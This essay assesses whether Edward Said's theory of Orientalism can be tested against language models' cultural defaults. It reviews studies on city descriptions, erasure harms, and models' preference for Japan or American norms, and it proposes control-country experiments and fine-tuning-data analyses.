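Reporting bias predicts that writers will mention something distinctive about a place, but not which distinctive fact they will choose. Saudi Arabia is a leading producer of desalinated water, which is at least as unusual to an English reader as sand, so reporting bias alone doesn't explain why writers choose dunes over desalination plants. The explanation also depends on who finds a fact unusual, and the assumed reader speaks English and probably lives in a rich country. Empire is part of the reason so many people write in English, so a theory of power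 might explain why this reader is the default, even if ordinary habits of writing explain the rest.

An experiment could test the claim about harm. Researchers would write short profiles of job applicants, differing only in nationality (Swiss or Saudi) and in whether they include a few words typical of the rewriter. Employers would decide whom to interview. If the added words cut the interview rate from 40 to 34 per cent for Saudis and from 40 to 39 per cent for the Swiss, the drop would be five percentage points larger for Saudis. If the two drops were about equal, this part of the reply would fail.

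Testing the claim about causes requires a different comparison. Researchers could pair countries that a corpus mentions about equally often and for which outsiders wrote a similar share of the text, perhaps Finland and Tunisia. They would then ask a model to describe the scenery of each country and explain a change of government there. If the model describes snow in Finland and sand in Tunisia but explains both changes of government by parties and elections, the word-use explanation is probably enough. If it explains the Finnish change by coalition talks and the Tunisian one by tradition, the difference would need another cause, and Said's theory offers one.

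## Whether the theory forbids any result

A comparison of Finland and Tunisia can count against Said's theory only if the theory's supporters say beforehand what a model should write about Tunisia. Two studies suggest that such predictions are hard to make. One found that a language model linked Western cities with culture and African ones with the economy. In the other, Zhao and Liu found that image generators represented Eastern countries mainly through culture, and the United States and Britain more through flags and other political symbols. These findings are nearly opposite, but both teams interpreted theirs as a colonial pattern.

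### Culture and economy in fifty cities

Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, asked PaLM, a Google model from 2022, to describe 50 cities. They used five prompts, such as "Can you describe [city]", and collected ten answers to each prompt for each city, 2,500 descriptions in all. Three raters marked which of nine themes each description contained, including history, government, social issues, culture and the economy. A theme counted if at least two raters marked it.

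Eight of the ten cities with the highest scores for culture were Western, and nine of the ten with the lowest were in Africa or Asia. For the economy, seven of the ten highest-scoring cities and two of the ten lowest were in Africa or Asia. Qadri and colleagues connect this pattern with a Western habit of depicting the global North as a place of civilisation and the South as a place with potential for development.

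The evidence is stronger for culture than for the economy. Of the 50 cities, 24 are in Africa or Asia if Istanbul counts as Asian, so ten cities picked at random would include about five of them. A random draw would include nine or more about once in 290 times, and seven or more about once in nine.

The results are clearest for Africa, where raters found the economy in 19.96 per cent of city descriptions, significantly more than for any other continent. But even there they found culture slightly more often, in 21.42 per cent. One of the five prompts also asked for a few paragraphs about the city's culture. If raters marked culture in every answer to that prompt, they found it in fewer than 2 per cent of the other African descriptions. Separate results for each prompt would show how much of the culture figure came from that prompt.

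The economic theme is also broad, covering business, growth and poverty. One published example describes a Nigerian city, presumably Lagos, as the country's commercial nerve centre. That is closer to a compliment than to a colonial stereotype, although the same sentence wrongly identifies the city as the capital.

Both studies could be right. Egypt was the only African country in the image study, whereas most of the African cities that PaLM described are south of the Sahara. "Culture" may also have different meanings in the two studies. In the descriptions of cities it mostly meant museums, art and architecture, while Zhao and Liu counted cultural symbols of any kind. A follower of Said might therefore predict that models present Western culture as achievement, with named works and artists, and Eastern culture as custom, with dress and ritual. This is a good prediction because it could turn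 out to be false, but neither team's scores distinguish achievement from custom.

Without a refinement of this kind, neither finding is good evidence for Said's theory. A result favours one theory over another only to the extent that the first made it more probable:

Odds after the result = odds before × *p*(result | theory) / *p*(result | rival)

If Said's theory gives the same probability to text that associates the East with culture as to text that associates it with economics, and the rival explanation does too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither result changes the odds between them. Predicting only that regions will be described differently is not enough, because the explanations based on wealth and on word use also predict differences.

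Qadri and colleagues had a reason to expect the direction they found for Africa. They cite research finding that Western journalism about Africa relies on terms such as "corruption", "poverty" and "economic growth". This is a narrower theory than Said's, and their result supports it better than it supports his.

### Cities that the model left out

Qadri and colleagues also tested omission, using PaLM 2, the next version of the model. They asked which city someone should visit for each of seven interests, including art, museums, a spiritual journey and "authentic places". They collected ten answers per interest from each of four chatbot set-ups, 280 in total.

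Cities in Southern Europe appeared in 48.9 per cent of the answers and cities in Western Europe in 41.1 per cent. No answer named a city in Central, Eastern or Western Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands.

Other regions do not fit a division between East and West. Eastern Asia appeared in 40.7 per cent of the answers, almost level with Western Europe. Australia and New Zealand appeared in 2.9 per cent, the same as Northern Africa. Eastern Europe, at 7.9 per cent, was close to Western Asia at 7.5 and Southern Asia at 8.9. Visitor numbers might explain these figures better, but the study did not compare the two.

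PaLM 2 seldom mentioned the Near East, and 79 per cent of its references to cities in Western Asia were to Jerusalem. This omission is especially hard to reconcile with Said's theory. He described Western authors, many of them travellers, who wrote constantly about the region, so one might expect a model trained on their books to send people to Cairo and Damascus.

It is also unclear what result would have counted as fair. London accounted for every reference to Northern Europe, and Paris for 94 per cent of those to Western Europe. Qadri and colleagues say this erases diversity within those regions. They also object that Southern Asia appeared often only for spiritual journeys. A region can therefore count as erased if it never appears, if only its most famous city appears, or if it appears for only one interest. Each complaint is reasonable, but a short list of cities could hardly avoid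 all three for every region.

### Said's critics on consistency

Some of this looseness comes from Said's book. The historian James Clifford, in *The Predicament of Culture* (1988), observed that Said sometimes writes as if Western texts distort a real Orient and sometimes as if the Orient exists only in the texts. A researcher testing a chatbot needs to choose between these two claims. Testing for distortion means comparing the chatbot's answers about Egypt with facts about Egypt, while testing for a pattern in the writing means comparing them with its answers about other places. The theory could fail either test, but not if its supporters switch to the other test whenever the results go against them.

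The Syrian philosopher Sadik Jalal al-'Azm made a related objection in his 1981 essay *Orientalism and orientalism in reverse*. Said had written that all cultures reshape the foreign cultures they meet. His example was medieval Christians, who wrongly assumed that Muhammad was to Islam what Christ was to Christianity. Al-'Azm rewrote the passage with the religions swapped. In his version, medieval Muslims assumed that Christ was to Christianity what Muhammad was to Islam, a human messenger, and so rejected the incarnation and the crucifixion. If every culture does this, finding it in Western writing is not evidence of something peculiar to the West.

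Al-’Azm, a sympathetic critic of Said, also suggested a better target. He thought that some of the statements Said attacked were true at the time. For example, religion did matter more to Moroccan peasants than to American farmers. The mistake was to treat this difference as permanent, when the supernatural had once been just as real to Europeans. A researcher can test for this mistake by checking whether a model's answer includes when a difference arose and what caused it.

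The literary theorist Aijaz Ahmad, in *In Theory* (1992), complained that Said's definitions of Orientalism disagree about when it began. In some passages it is as old as Greek tragedy, and in others it is a product of the late eighteenth century. A model trained only on European texts from before 1700 should show Orientalism if it is ancient, but much less of it if it came with modern empires.

Malik (2021), in *Orientalism and ahistoricism*, also reports Ahmad's objection that Said treated Europe as homogeneous. Researchers who average Finland, Sicily and Ohio into a single "West" make the same mistake and lose their most useful comparisons.

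In *For Lust of Knowing* (2006), the British historian Robert Irwin criticised Said's choice of countries. He pointed out that German and Hungarian scholars dominated Oriental studies in the nineteenth century, although their countries had no colonies in the East. Ignaz Goldziher, one of the scholars Said criticised, was Hungarian.

German scholarship is probably the closest historical equivalent of a control group. If German writers used the same images as the British and French, the images did not require the writer's own country to have an empire, and if they used different ones, Said's link between writing and ruling looks stronger. Said suggested some of both. He thought the Orient of German writers was scholarly and never "actual" in the way Egypt was for Lane, but that they shared the intellectual authority of British and French writers over the Orient.

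#### Said's replies

In his 1994 afterword, Said called his book "explicitly anti-essentialist" and repeated that he had no interest in showing what the true Orient was. However, he also objected that Orientalism takes an essentialist view of a human reality that is varied, complex and changing. His objection assumes at least that the region is varied and that it changes. These are modest assumptions, and a researcher can check whether a model understates variety or change more for Egypt than for Poland.

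Said was less interested in the charge of inconsistency. In *Orientalism Reconsidered* (1985), he answered that his critics had not explained why consistency was a virtue. In the afterword to *Orientalism*, he said he was glad that rigorous academics had attacked his theoretical inconsistencies, and called the work "a partisan book, not a theoretical machine". He valued the unpredictability of writers such as Massignon and did not want a system that would remove it.

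In 1978 Said reproached himself for leaving out German scholars, but by 1985 he considered the objection to this omission superficial or trivial. In 1994 he acknowledged that German and other scholars had made real contributions to knowledge, and argued that this did not conflict with his claim about the attitudes that prevailed in the field as a whole. His argument answers the complaint that he was unfair to good scholars, but not Irwin's objection, which is about whether those attitudes depended on empire.

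These are reasonable replies from a literary critic, who can learn a great deal from Flaubert without predicting the next novel. They are less helpful to researchers who use the book to explain language model text. Those researchers need a systematic theory, which Said declined to build, so they will have to supply the missing definitions themselves.

### When romance and contempt count alike

The best defence of the theory is that romantic and contemptuous portrayals both deny people equality. Some nineteenth-century opponents of votes for women said that women were too foolish for politics, and others reached the same conclusion by saying that they were too pure. Similarly, a model might portray Egypt as a land of ancient wisdom or as a development problem, but neither portrayal shows Egyptians running their own affairs.

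The book supports this defence well. Said wrote that Orientalism depends on a "flexible positional superiority", which lets a Westerner have many relationships with the Orient and keep the upper hand in all of them. He mentioned an Orient fit for display in museums and one that illustrated theories of economic development. He would probably not have been surprised that one study found cultural stereotypes and the other found economic ones.

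Al-'Azm gives two examples of how praise can preserve the division between East and West. Massignon admired the spirituality of the Islamic East but still treated East and West as having different natures, and al-'Azm could not understand why Said praised him so highly. In the second example, a Syrian writer noticed that the Arabic word for "man" is related to words for companionship, and concluded that the Arab mind naturally sees people as brothers, while Europeans follow Hobbes in seeing them as wolves. This reverses the ranking but still gives each people a fixed essence.

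The argument about votes for women works because anyone can check whether women could vote, whatever people said about their character. The defence of Said's theory needs a similar sign of inequality, one that does not depend on whether the description is flattering, cultural or economic. A researcher could use the share of political decisions that an answer attributes to local people, if they also measured it for other regions.

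The claim becomes untestable when the description is the only evidence of inequality. If the model describes festivals, it has made the East exotic. If it describes ports and factories, it has reduced the East to a development project, and if it doesn't mention the East, it has erased it. Treating the region exactly like Europe may not avoid criticism either. Shahid's scale, for example, penalises unlabelled European concepts as well as cultural explanations. A careful answer could avoid both penalties, but if a critic can choose which one to apply after reading the answer, nearly any answer will confirm the theory.

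As a partial safeguard, raters could read descriptions with the place names removed and judge whether the writer treats the people as equals. A passage about pyramids would still reveal the place, but the method might work for answers about elections, schools or hospitals.

### Saying what a harmless answer would be

A similar problem affects research on harm. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that nobody can establish that a model has erased something without an idea of a better output. They say that a researcher should specify six things, which are easier to follow with the descriptions of African cities as an example:

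- The target is what the model may have erased, here the cultural life of the cities.
- The object of analysis is where the researcher looks, here PaLM's descriptions.
- The background conditions are the unjust patterns that the output should not repeat, here the Western media's treatment of the global South.
- The base knowledge is what the output should reflect, here what people know about each city, possibly including sources in other languages.
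- The alternative is an output that would repeat the unjust patterns less.
- The de-emphasis is how the actual output gives the target less weight than the alternative does.

Their example is a news summary that says a man "died in an officer-involved shooting" rather than that police officers shot and killed him. They object that this wording conceals who fired.

Liu and colleagues credit Qadri and colleagues with describing the background conditions in detail, but had to infer the alternative, which seems to be that models should include equal amounts of information about every country's culture. Liu and colleagues also question the study of geographical erasure by Schwöbel and colleagues, asking why a model's probabilities should match each country's share of English speakers rather than, for instance, its share of the model's users.

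Requiring equal amounts of culture would be a clear standard, but it conflicts with the image study. By this standard, more culture would improve the descriptions of African cities, while Zhao and Liu's index goes down when a picture of Egypt contains more cultural symbols. A developer trying to satisfy both would need to know which kind of culture to add and which to remove, and neither study provides that information.

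The alternative can be hard to state. Liu and colleagues mention the question "What gives life to the body?", which a model may answer only from a Western perspective. It is not obvious how many other traditions a good answer should cover. Liu and colleagues still recommend trying to state the alternative, which seems right, since a developer cannot train a model towards an unspecified improvement.

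Their framework does not by itself make a theory testable, because it lets researchers start with an output that looks wrong and work out the alternative afterwards. That is sensible for finding harms, but anyone testing Said's theory needs to write down the alternative before seeing the outputs. The framework also leaves open what caused the erasure.

### A test that the theory could fail

A fair test needs a control region that is not usually called the Orient but that English-language writers might still describe in stock phrases. If the model describes the control the same way it describes the Orient, Said's theory does not explain the pattern. The table applies this test to the earlier predictions and adds the prediction about custom and achievement.

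| Prediction | What to measure | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The region is one whole | Share of answers about Egypt that generalise about all Arabs or the Middle East | Romania, for claims about all eastern Europeans | Romania's share is as high |
| Its people lack agency | Share of political changes in Tunisia that the answer attributes to named local people or groups | The same questions about Romania | Tunisia's share is as high |
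| It belongs to an earlier time | Share of answers about rural Egypt that call people "still" traditional and give no date or cause | Rural Mississippi | Mississippi's share is as high |
| It is exotic | Share of answers about buses, taxes and dentists in Morocco that mention stock scenery | Finland | Finland's share is as high |
| Only its ideas need a label | Share of Islamic political ideas that the answer identifies as Islamic | Catholic political ideas, in answers about Poland | The answer labels Catholic ideas as often |
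| Culture explains its politics | Share of the causes given for Lebanon's civil war that are cultural | Finland's civil war of 1918 | Finland's share is as high |
| Its culture is custom, not achievement | Share of cultural references to Cairo that name a work or its maker | Bucharest | Cairo's share is as high |

The controls test different alternatives to Said's theory. Few English-speaking readers know much about Finland's civil war, so if a large share of the causes models give for it are cultural, that would suggest they use culture to explain any unfamiliar conflict. Rural Mississippi is English-speaking and belongs to the most powerful country in the West, but Americans often portray it as backward. If models describe it much as they describe rural Egypt, prejudice against poor or rural places is a better explanation than Said's. Each row would need more than one pair of places, because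 wars and villages differ in many ways.

Someone who accepts Bakić-Hayden's nested version of Orientalism would expect eastern Europe to get some of the same treatment, so a similar result for Romania would not refute that version. They should predict in advance that Romania will fall between Tunisia and France, and accept that the prediction has failed if Romania falls elsewhere.

The researcher also has to decide how small a difference counts as no difference. Suppose the margin is five percentage points, and stock scenery appears in 30 per cent of the answers about Morocco and 28 per cent of those about Finland. With 400 independent answers for each country, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +8 points, so the test is inconclusive. With 2,000 for each, the interval runs from about −1 to +4.8 points, which is entirely below the margin, so the prediction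 has failed.

The results for Finland and Switzerland already count against the row on exotic description, at least for rewritten image prompts. The row on political causes has no comparable result yet. If the theory fails to explain exotic scenery but correctly predicts how models describe political causes, it would be reasonable to keep Orientalism only as an explanation of how models write about politics.

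## Where models' cultural defaults come from

Several teams have compared base models with the assistants made from them to find out whether cultural defaults come from pretraining or post-training. Most studied which country a model's answers mention or assume when the user names none, a simpler question than how a model explains a civil war.

Findings about models' cultural defaults depend on how researchers ask. In recent studies, models often named Japan when asked to pick a country themselves, but their answers usually fit American or British culture when none was specified.

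### Models that have to pick a place

For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) prepared 1,320 short questions on 11 topics, from food and beliefs to politics and the economy, and translated them into 24 languages. A typical question asked what values shape family life "in region/place" and told the model to be brief and choose the place. They put every question to eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2. Another model then recorded up to five countries that each answer named or clearly implied. The researchers checked 264 of its judgements and found 98 per cent correct.

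Most answers named a country where the language of the question is official, with shares ranging from 43 per cent for Command R to 78 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Among other countries, five of the eight models named Japan most often. Japan tied with the United States for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o-mini and Command R named the United States more often than Japan. In total, the eight models mentioned Japan 13,261 times, the United States 9,518 times, India 3,940 times and Egypt 1,280 times.

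These totals exaggerate Japan's lead over the United States. They leave out mentions of a country in its own language, so they omit 2,028 mentions of the United States in answers to English questions but include 2,893 mentions of Japan in the same answers. Without the English and Japanese questions, Japan's lead shrinks from 39 to 18 per cent. Japan leads in 11 of the remaining 22 languages and the United States in the other 11, which include Korean, Persian and Swahili. Japan's prominence is still remarkable, since models mentioned it more often than the United States even in English.

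The culture that models choose most often can change when they are given a fixed list. *DiSCo* (2026) had six models choose among 12 cultures without any information about the user. They chose Britain 18.2 per cent of the time and the United States 17.0 per cent, compared with the 8.3 per cent each culture would get in an even split.

### Before and after fine-tuning

To find out when the preference for Japan arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put the English questions to base models and to the assistants made from them. They measured how evenly each model spread its mentions with normalised entropy. If *pᵢ* is the share of mentions that go to country *i*, and *k* is the number of different countries mentioned, the usual formula is

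Normalised entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* / ln *k*

A model that mentions four countries equally often scores 1. A model that mentions one of the four 85 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent each scores 0.42.

The most informative models were the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute also publishes the version that exists after supervised fine-tuning and before the later stages:

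| Model | Stage | Normalised entropy | Countries mentioned | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Base | 0.84 | 102 | 64 | 97 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.63 | 151 | 130 | 520 |
| | Final | 0.64 | 158 | 163 | 566 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Base | 0.77 | 88 | 61 | 216 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.65 | 151 | 361 | 390 |
| | Final | 0.71 | 161 | 221 | 368 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Base | 0.74 | 114 | 35 | 186 |
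| | Fine-tuned | 0.66 | 145 | 395 | 212 |
| | Final | 0.64 | 124 | 478 | 171 |

OLMo-2-7B changed the most, from an entropy score of 0.84 over 102 countries to 0.63 over 151. By the usual formula, this is equivalent to going from 49 equally mentioned countries to 24. In all three models, entropy fell at supervised fine-tuning, and only OLMo-2-32B recovered much of the loss later. The fine-tuned models mentioned more countries than the base models, but they mentioned many of them only once or twice and mentioned Japan and the United States repeatedly.

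The researchers also compared eight pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Average entropy fell from 0.73 before tuning to 0.65 after. They write that it fell for every model, but their table shows a slight rise for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.70 to 0.71. They also divide entropy by ln *k*, which lowers the score of a model that mentions more countries. Without this division, both Gemma models spread their mentions more evenly after tuning, so variety usually falls, but not in every model.

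#### Two problems with the comparison

The researchers used a different prompt for the base models, which do not reliably answer a bare question. It began with four worked examples, two of which chose a country and described its religion or sacred texts. If a base model's answer repeated a country from the examples, the researchers counted it as no answer. The examples about religion might have encouraged the base models to mention countries such as India, and the filter removed some answers that the models might have given without the examples.

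As a check, the researchers gave three tuned OLMo models the same prompt as the base models. Japan and the United States remained prominent, although the wording affected the two smaller models more than the large one. The prompt therefore does not explain the whole change, but it may have affected how large the change was.

Base models also left many more questions without a usable answer, an average of 243 out of 1,320 compared with 13 for the tuned models. A tuned model could therefore mention a country more often simply because it answered more questions. Dividing the average number of mentions by the number of usable answers corrects for this:

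| Country | Mentions, base | Mentions, tuned | Per 100 usable answers, base | Per 100 usable answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 148 | 341 | 13.7 | 26.1 |
| United States | 299 | 343 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| India | 146 | 92 | 13.6 | 7.0 |
| France | 53 | 23 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Russia | 26 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Egypt | 22 | 14 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

On this measure, tuning nearly doubled the rate for Japan and left the average for the United States about the same. The change for the United States differed widely between models. With tuning, Mistral-7B's mentions of the country rose from 146 to 580, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 606 to 386.

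Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the first clear signs of the bias appear after supervised fine-tuning, not during pretraining. That is probably right about Japan's lead over other foreign countries. But the base models already mentioned Japan slightly more than India and almost three times as often as France, so fine-tuning enlarged a preference that came from the corpus. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about how strongly models differentiate between cultures. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, four base models scored between 0.51 and 0.55, and their tuned versions between 0.60 and 0.74.

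### Answers that assume a country without naming it

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the unstated default in the internal activity of the tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret, such as one that responded to olives and olive oil. The team used 4,334 statements about 22 countries to work out which features best distinguished the countries and what pattern of features was typical of each.

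They then gave the model creative writing prompts that named no country and compared the features active in each response with the typical patterns for the 22 countries. The closest match was the United States for 33.1 per cent of responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9 per cent. Japan was among the 22 countries but was not a common match.

This method matches every response to its closest country, even if the response has no particular setting. Seven of the 22 labels were for mainly English-speaking places, including separate labels for England, Scotland and the United Kingdom, and none was for a country in sub-Saharan Africa. A bland story in English therefore had a good chance of matching an English-speaking country.

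*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, October 2026), a study of practical advice, supports the result without relying on that list. It describes 9,261 everyday situations based on published profiles of 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present. According to the profile of Indonesia, the host should put it aside and open it later. When the prompt did not name a country, the advice of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points.

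Arif and colleagues also measured how much naming each country in a prompt changed the models' internal activity. Naming the United States changed it least in all three models, which suggests that when no country is named, the models process the situation much as if it were American.

#### Whether tuning makes the default more American

*Location Not Found* compares base and tuned models more cleanly than the Japan study does, because both kinds received the same prompt with three neutral examples, such as arithmetic questions. The researchers asked about facts that differ between countries, such as the emergency number or the legal drinking age, without naming a country. They measured American bias in 11 languages other than English as the share of answers that include the American fact, minus the share expected because the local fact matches the American one. The average score over 32 models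 was 0.24 (50 per cent minus 26 per cent).

In every model family compared, the tuned models scored higher than the base models, probably because tuned models list more answers. One model, asked in Korean for "my international phone code", gave the code for Korea but also those for Japan, the United States and Canada. The rise in the American score had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of extra answers tuning produced.

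The score counts an answer as American if the American fact appears anywhere in it, so a list of ten countries counts as much as an answer that mentions only the United States. Part of the increase comes from longer answers. But length does not explain why the United States is so often among the countries added, even though a person asking in Korean seldom needs its phone code.

### How one model can have several defaults

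Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do with a present from a guest, and it recommends opening the present at once and thanking the guest warmly. The user then asks it to describe gift-giving customs in a country of its choice, and it describes careful wrapping and polite refusals in Japan. Khanuja and colleagues' method would probably match the advice to the United States or Britain, while the Japan study would record Japan for the description. Both results would be correct, because the first measures which culture the model's advice fits and the second measures which country the model chooses to describe.

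Real models can have more than two defaults. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) asked models to guess a user's country without any clues. Most responses declined to guess, but the most common guess was the United States, and one Qwen model gave it 94 per cent of the time. When asked to read a temperature or estimate a distance from a picture, the models mostly used metric units, which most Americans do not use, but they gave prices in dollars.

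Miao and colleagues then tested words that people in different countries apply differently, such as "evening" and "some". They compared a neutral conversation with one in which the user mentioned a country, either directly or through clues such as the name of a local shop. If mentioning a country hardly changed the model's choice of word, its default was presumably close to that country's usage. The United States was not the closest country for any of the three models. When the user said they were from the United States, Gemma-4-31B changed 9.8 per cent of its answers, compared with 5.3 per cent for India.

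The margin of error for each country was about 4.3 points, so the exact order means little. The result does not necessarily conflict with Arif and colleagues' finding that naming the United States changed models' internal activity least. They tested different models, and on social norms, and a model could default to American manners without defaulting to an American idea of when evening begins.

A model's cultural default can vary by subject, even within a single kind of writing. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) collected 600 metaphors from Gemini 3 Flash for time, death, success, family and freedom. Some prompts named no culture, and others named the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil. The researchers used vectors that represent meaning to test whether the default metaphors, written without a named culture, were closer to the American ones or to those for each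 other country. The default metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones in six of the 20 comparisons, and 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. In the other two, they were closer to the Japanese metaphors for success and the Brazilian metaphors for freedom. They were not significantly closer to the American metaphors than to the Japanese ones for any subject.

These distances also depend on how much local colour the model adds when a prompt names a country. For death in India, 17 of the 20 metaphors described a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside it into the sky. A general metaphor for death will be far from these, whether or not it is American in any way.

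In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2026) looked for cultures that a model's internal activity points to before it answers. They trained a second model to describe this activity in words at each layer, or successive step of processing. When Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the descriptions for some earlier layers were about snacks in Japan. Later ones mentioned Korea and then hotteok, a filled pancake, which was the model's answer. Japan was the most common wrong culture in Llama's descriptions for all ten countries tested, including Algeria and Spain. For Gemma-3-4B, the usual wrong culture was the United States.

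The model that writes the descriptions may also be biased toward Japan and might mention it whenever the activity is unclear. If the descriptions are accurate, they suggest that Japan is more than a polite default Llama selects at the end of an answer. But Yu and colleagues used only tuned models, so we can't tell from their results whether the association with Japan came from pretraining.

### Is culture what others have?

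A follower of Said could find a familiar pattern in these results. Models give practical advice as though everyone lived in an English-speaking country, but they describe Japan when the subject is culture. On that reading, Western life is the normal case that needs no description, and "culture" is something other people have.

The answers to English questions partly support this reading. Only 31 per cent of them named a country where English is an official language, the lowest figure for any of the 24 languages, even though India counts as such a country. The figure for German was 70 per cent. But Russian, at 36 per cent, was close to English, and for most other languages, including Arabic and Hindi, the models usually chose a country where people speak the language, which for Hindi was mostly India.

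The amount of text in a language does not fully explain these differences. German and Russian each make up about 6 per cent of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, yet their figures differ widely.

*Location Not Found* also provides some support. Models seem more likely to assume an American context for questions about language and the state, where the American bias was between 0.23 and 0.30, than for questions about leisure and culture, where it was only 0.07. However, the answers about leisure and culture mostly fitted the most populous countries that use the language of the question, rather than a distant, exotic place.

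In the Japan study, Japan and the United States were prominent in every topic, but Japan ranked only third in politics and fourth in history. The United States led in geography and the economy. A reader of Said might expect this division, which associates the East with customs and the West with more serious subjects. The other prominent countries fit it less well, since China stood out in politics, Greece in beliefs and France in history.

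The United States was the models' second most common example of culture, after Japan. This also counts against the Orientalist reading, because models that treated only other people as having culture should rarely choose the United States. In OLMo-2-7B, fine-tuning raised mentions of the United States from 97 to 520.

India and Egypt are a more serious problem for Orientalism as an explanation. After fine-tuning, the rate at which models mentioned each country fell by almost half. If fine-tuning brought out an old Western taste for the East, both rates should have risen, because Said drew much of his evidence from writing about Egypt, and British writers produced a vast literature about India. Orientalism can explain why a model might favor foreign cultures, but not why it would favor Japan, which Said hardly discussed.

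The view that models favour rich countries fits the results for Japan, India and Egypt better, but it does not explain why tuning reduced mentions of France and Germany by more than half.

### Possible causes in post-training

Tuning may only exaggerate what the base model already prefers. Tuned models generally give less varied answers, which can turn a small preference into a large one. But the base models mentioned the United States twice as often as Japan, so exaggeration alone should have widened the American lead, yet Japan caught up after tuning. Exaggeration could still be part of the explanation if Japan was narrowly ahead on many individual questions before tuning, but the published totals cannot show whether it was.

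#### The example answers

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning are a more likely cause, because the shift in the OLMo models occurred at that stage. Fine-tuning mainly increased mentions of the United States in OLMo-2-7B, but in OLMo-3-7B it increased mentions of Japan from 35 to 395 and of the United States only from 186 to 212. Different example answers could explain this contrast, although the base models also differed.

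Shared examples might also explain why models from competing companies mention the same country most often. If an early, widely used chatbot often mentioned Japan, developers who trained later models on its answers could have passed the habit on. This would resemble Said's chain of writers who copied from Lane, but it wouldn't depend on a particular view of the East, either in the models or among their developers. The habit could have started with examples written by a contractor who happened to like Japan.

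#### Reward models

Preference training could favour Japan if reward models give higher scores to answers that mention it. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested this idea on a reward model called Starling. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, filled in the answer with each of 181 countries, and ranked the countries by Starling's scores.

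Starling's ranking of countries closely followed Americans' opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the countries that also appeared in a 2017 Gallup poll. Japan came third in both, behind Britain and Canada, while Iraq, Afghanistan and North Korea were near the bottom of both. The full list was less predictable, with Morocco at the top.

But the language model the developers trained with Starling did not adopt this ranking. Its preferences stayed close to those of its base model, probably because few such questions came up during preference training. Ryan and colleagues did find that tuning changed models' answers to opinion surveys. Llama 2's agreement with Americans was 0.3 percentage points higher than with Jordanians before tuning and 4.5 points higher after. Agreement also shifted towards Americans relative to people in China and Nigeria.

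These were small models from 2023, and preference training now covers a much wider range of requests. Even so, the finding makes reward models a weaker explanation for the preference for Japan than the example answers. The OLMo results also support this, because the preference appeared before the later stages of training. Those stages then reduced mentions of Japan in OLMo-2-32B and increased them in OLMo-3-7B.

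#### A taste for pleasant examples

People who write or judge answers may also prefer examples that are unlikely to upset anyone. Japan's customs, food and festivals are well known, and Americans have a high opinion of the country, so a contractor who needs an example of table manners can mention it without causing an argument. This explanation also fits the fall in mentions of Russia, which tuning cut from 2.4 to 0.2 per 100 usable answers.

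Britain and France did about as well as Japan in the Gallup polls, yet tuned models mentioned both less often than base models did, so popularity alone does not explain which countries tuned models favour. To serve as the best example, a country may need to be both popular and clearly different from the reader's own. That would favour Japan over Britain, though it is less clear why it would not help France or Italy.

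This explanation overlaps with Said's, because many of the writers he studied also looked to the East for something attractive and different. But travel editors have the same preference when they choose a cover, and the evidence so far does not show whether the habit is colonial or editorial.

### What the fine-tuning data could show

The Allen Institute publishes the data it used to fine-tune OLMo, so researchers could look for the cause there by selecting questions that name no country and counting which countries the answers mention. If Japan appears in a quarter of the answers used for OLMo-3 but seldom in those used for OLMo-2, the fine-tuning data would be the obvious explanation for the difference between the models. If Japan is rare in both, the models must have learned something more general, such as a tendency to give one vivid and agreeable example.

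Some collections record whether a person or a model wrote each answer, and which model, so counting would also show where the relevant answers came from. If the Japanese examples were concentrated in one model's answers, that would support the idea that the habit spreads from one chatbot to another.

Changing the examples would provide stronger evidence than counting them. A team could take one base model and fine-tune several copies, each with a slightly different set of examples, then put the same 1,320 questions to every copy. The explanations predict different results:

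| Change to the examples | Result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Remove answers that choose Japan | Japan falls to about its rate in the base model | The examples taught the preference directly |
| Remove answers that choose Japan | Japan stays as high as before | The preference comes from pretraining, or from the style of the examples |
| Remove answers that choose Japan | South Korea or Italy takes Japan's place | A taste for pleasant examples |
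| Remove answers that choose Japan | Egypt, India and other countries once called the Orient take its place | The Orientalist reading |
| Replace answers written by models with answers written by people | Japan falls | Models passed the preference on to each other |

Each copy should also answer questions like the one about the birthday present, since removing Japan from the examples might change the chosen example but leave the unstated default American. Fine-tuning can affect how models handle social norms in general. When Arif and colleagues put a false norm into the prompt, the three models gave advice that fitted the country's real norm in 16 to 43 per cent of cases. After the team fine-tuned them on examples containing false norms, this rose to 85 to 93 per cent, even for countries not in the examples.

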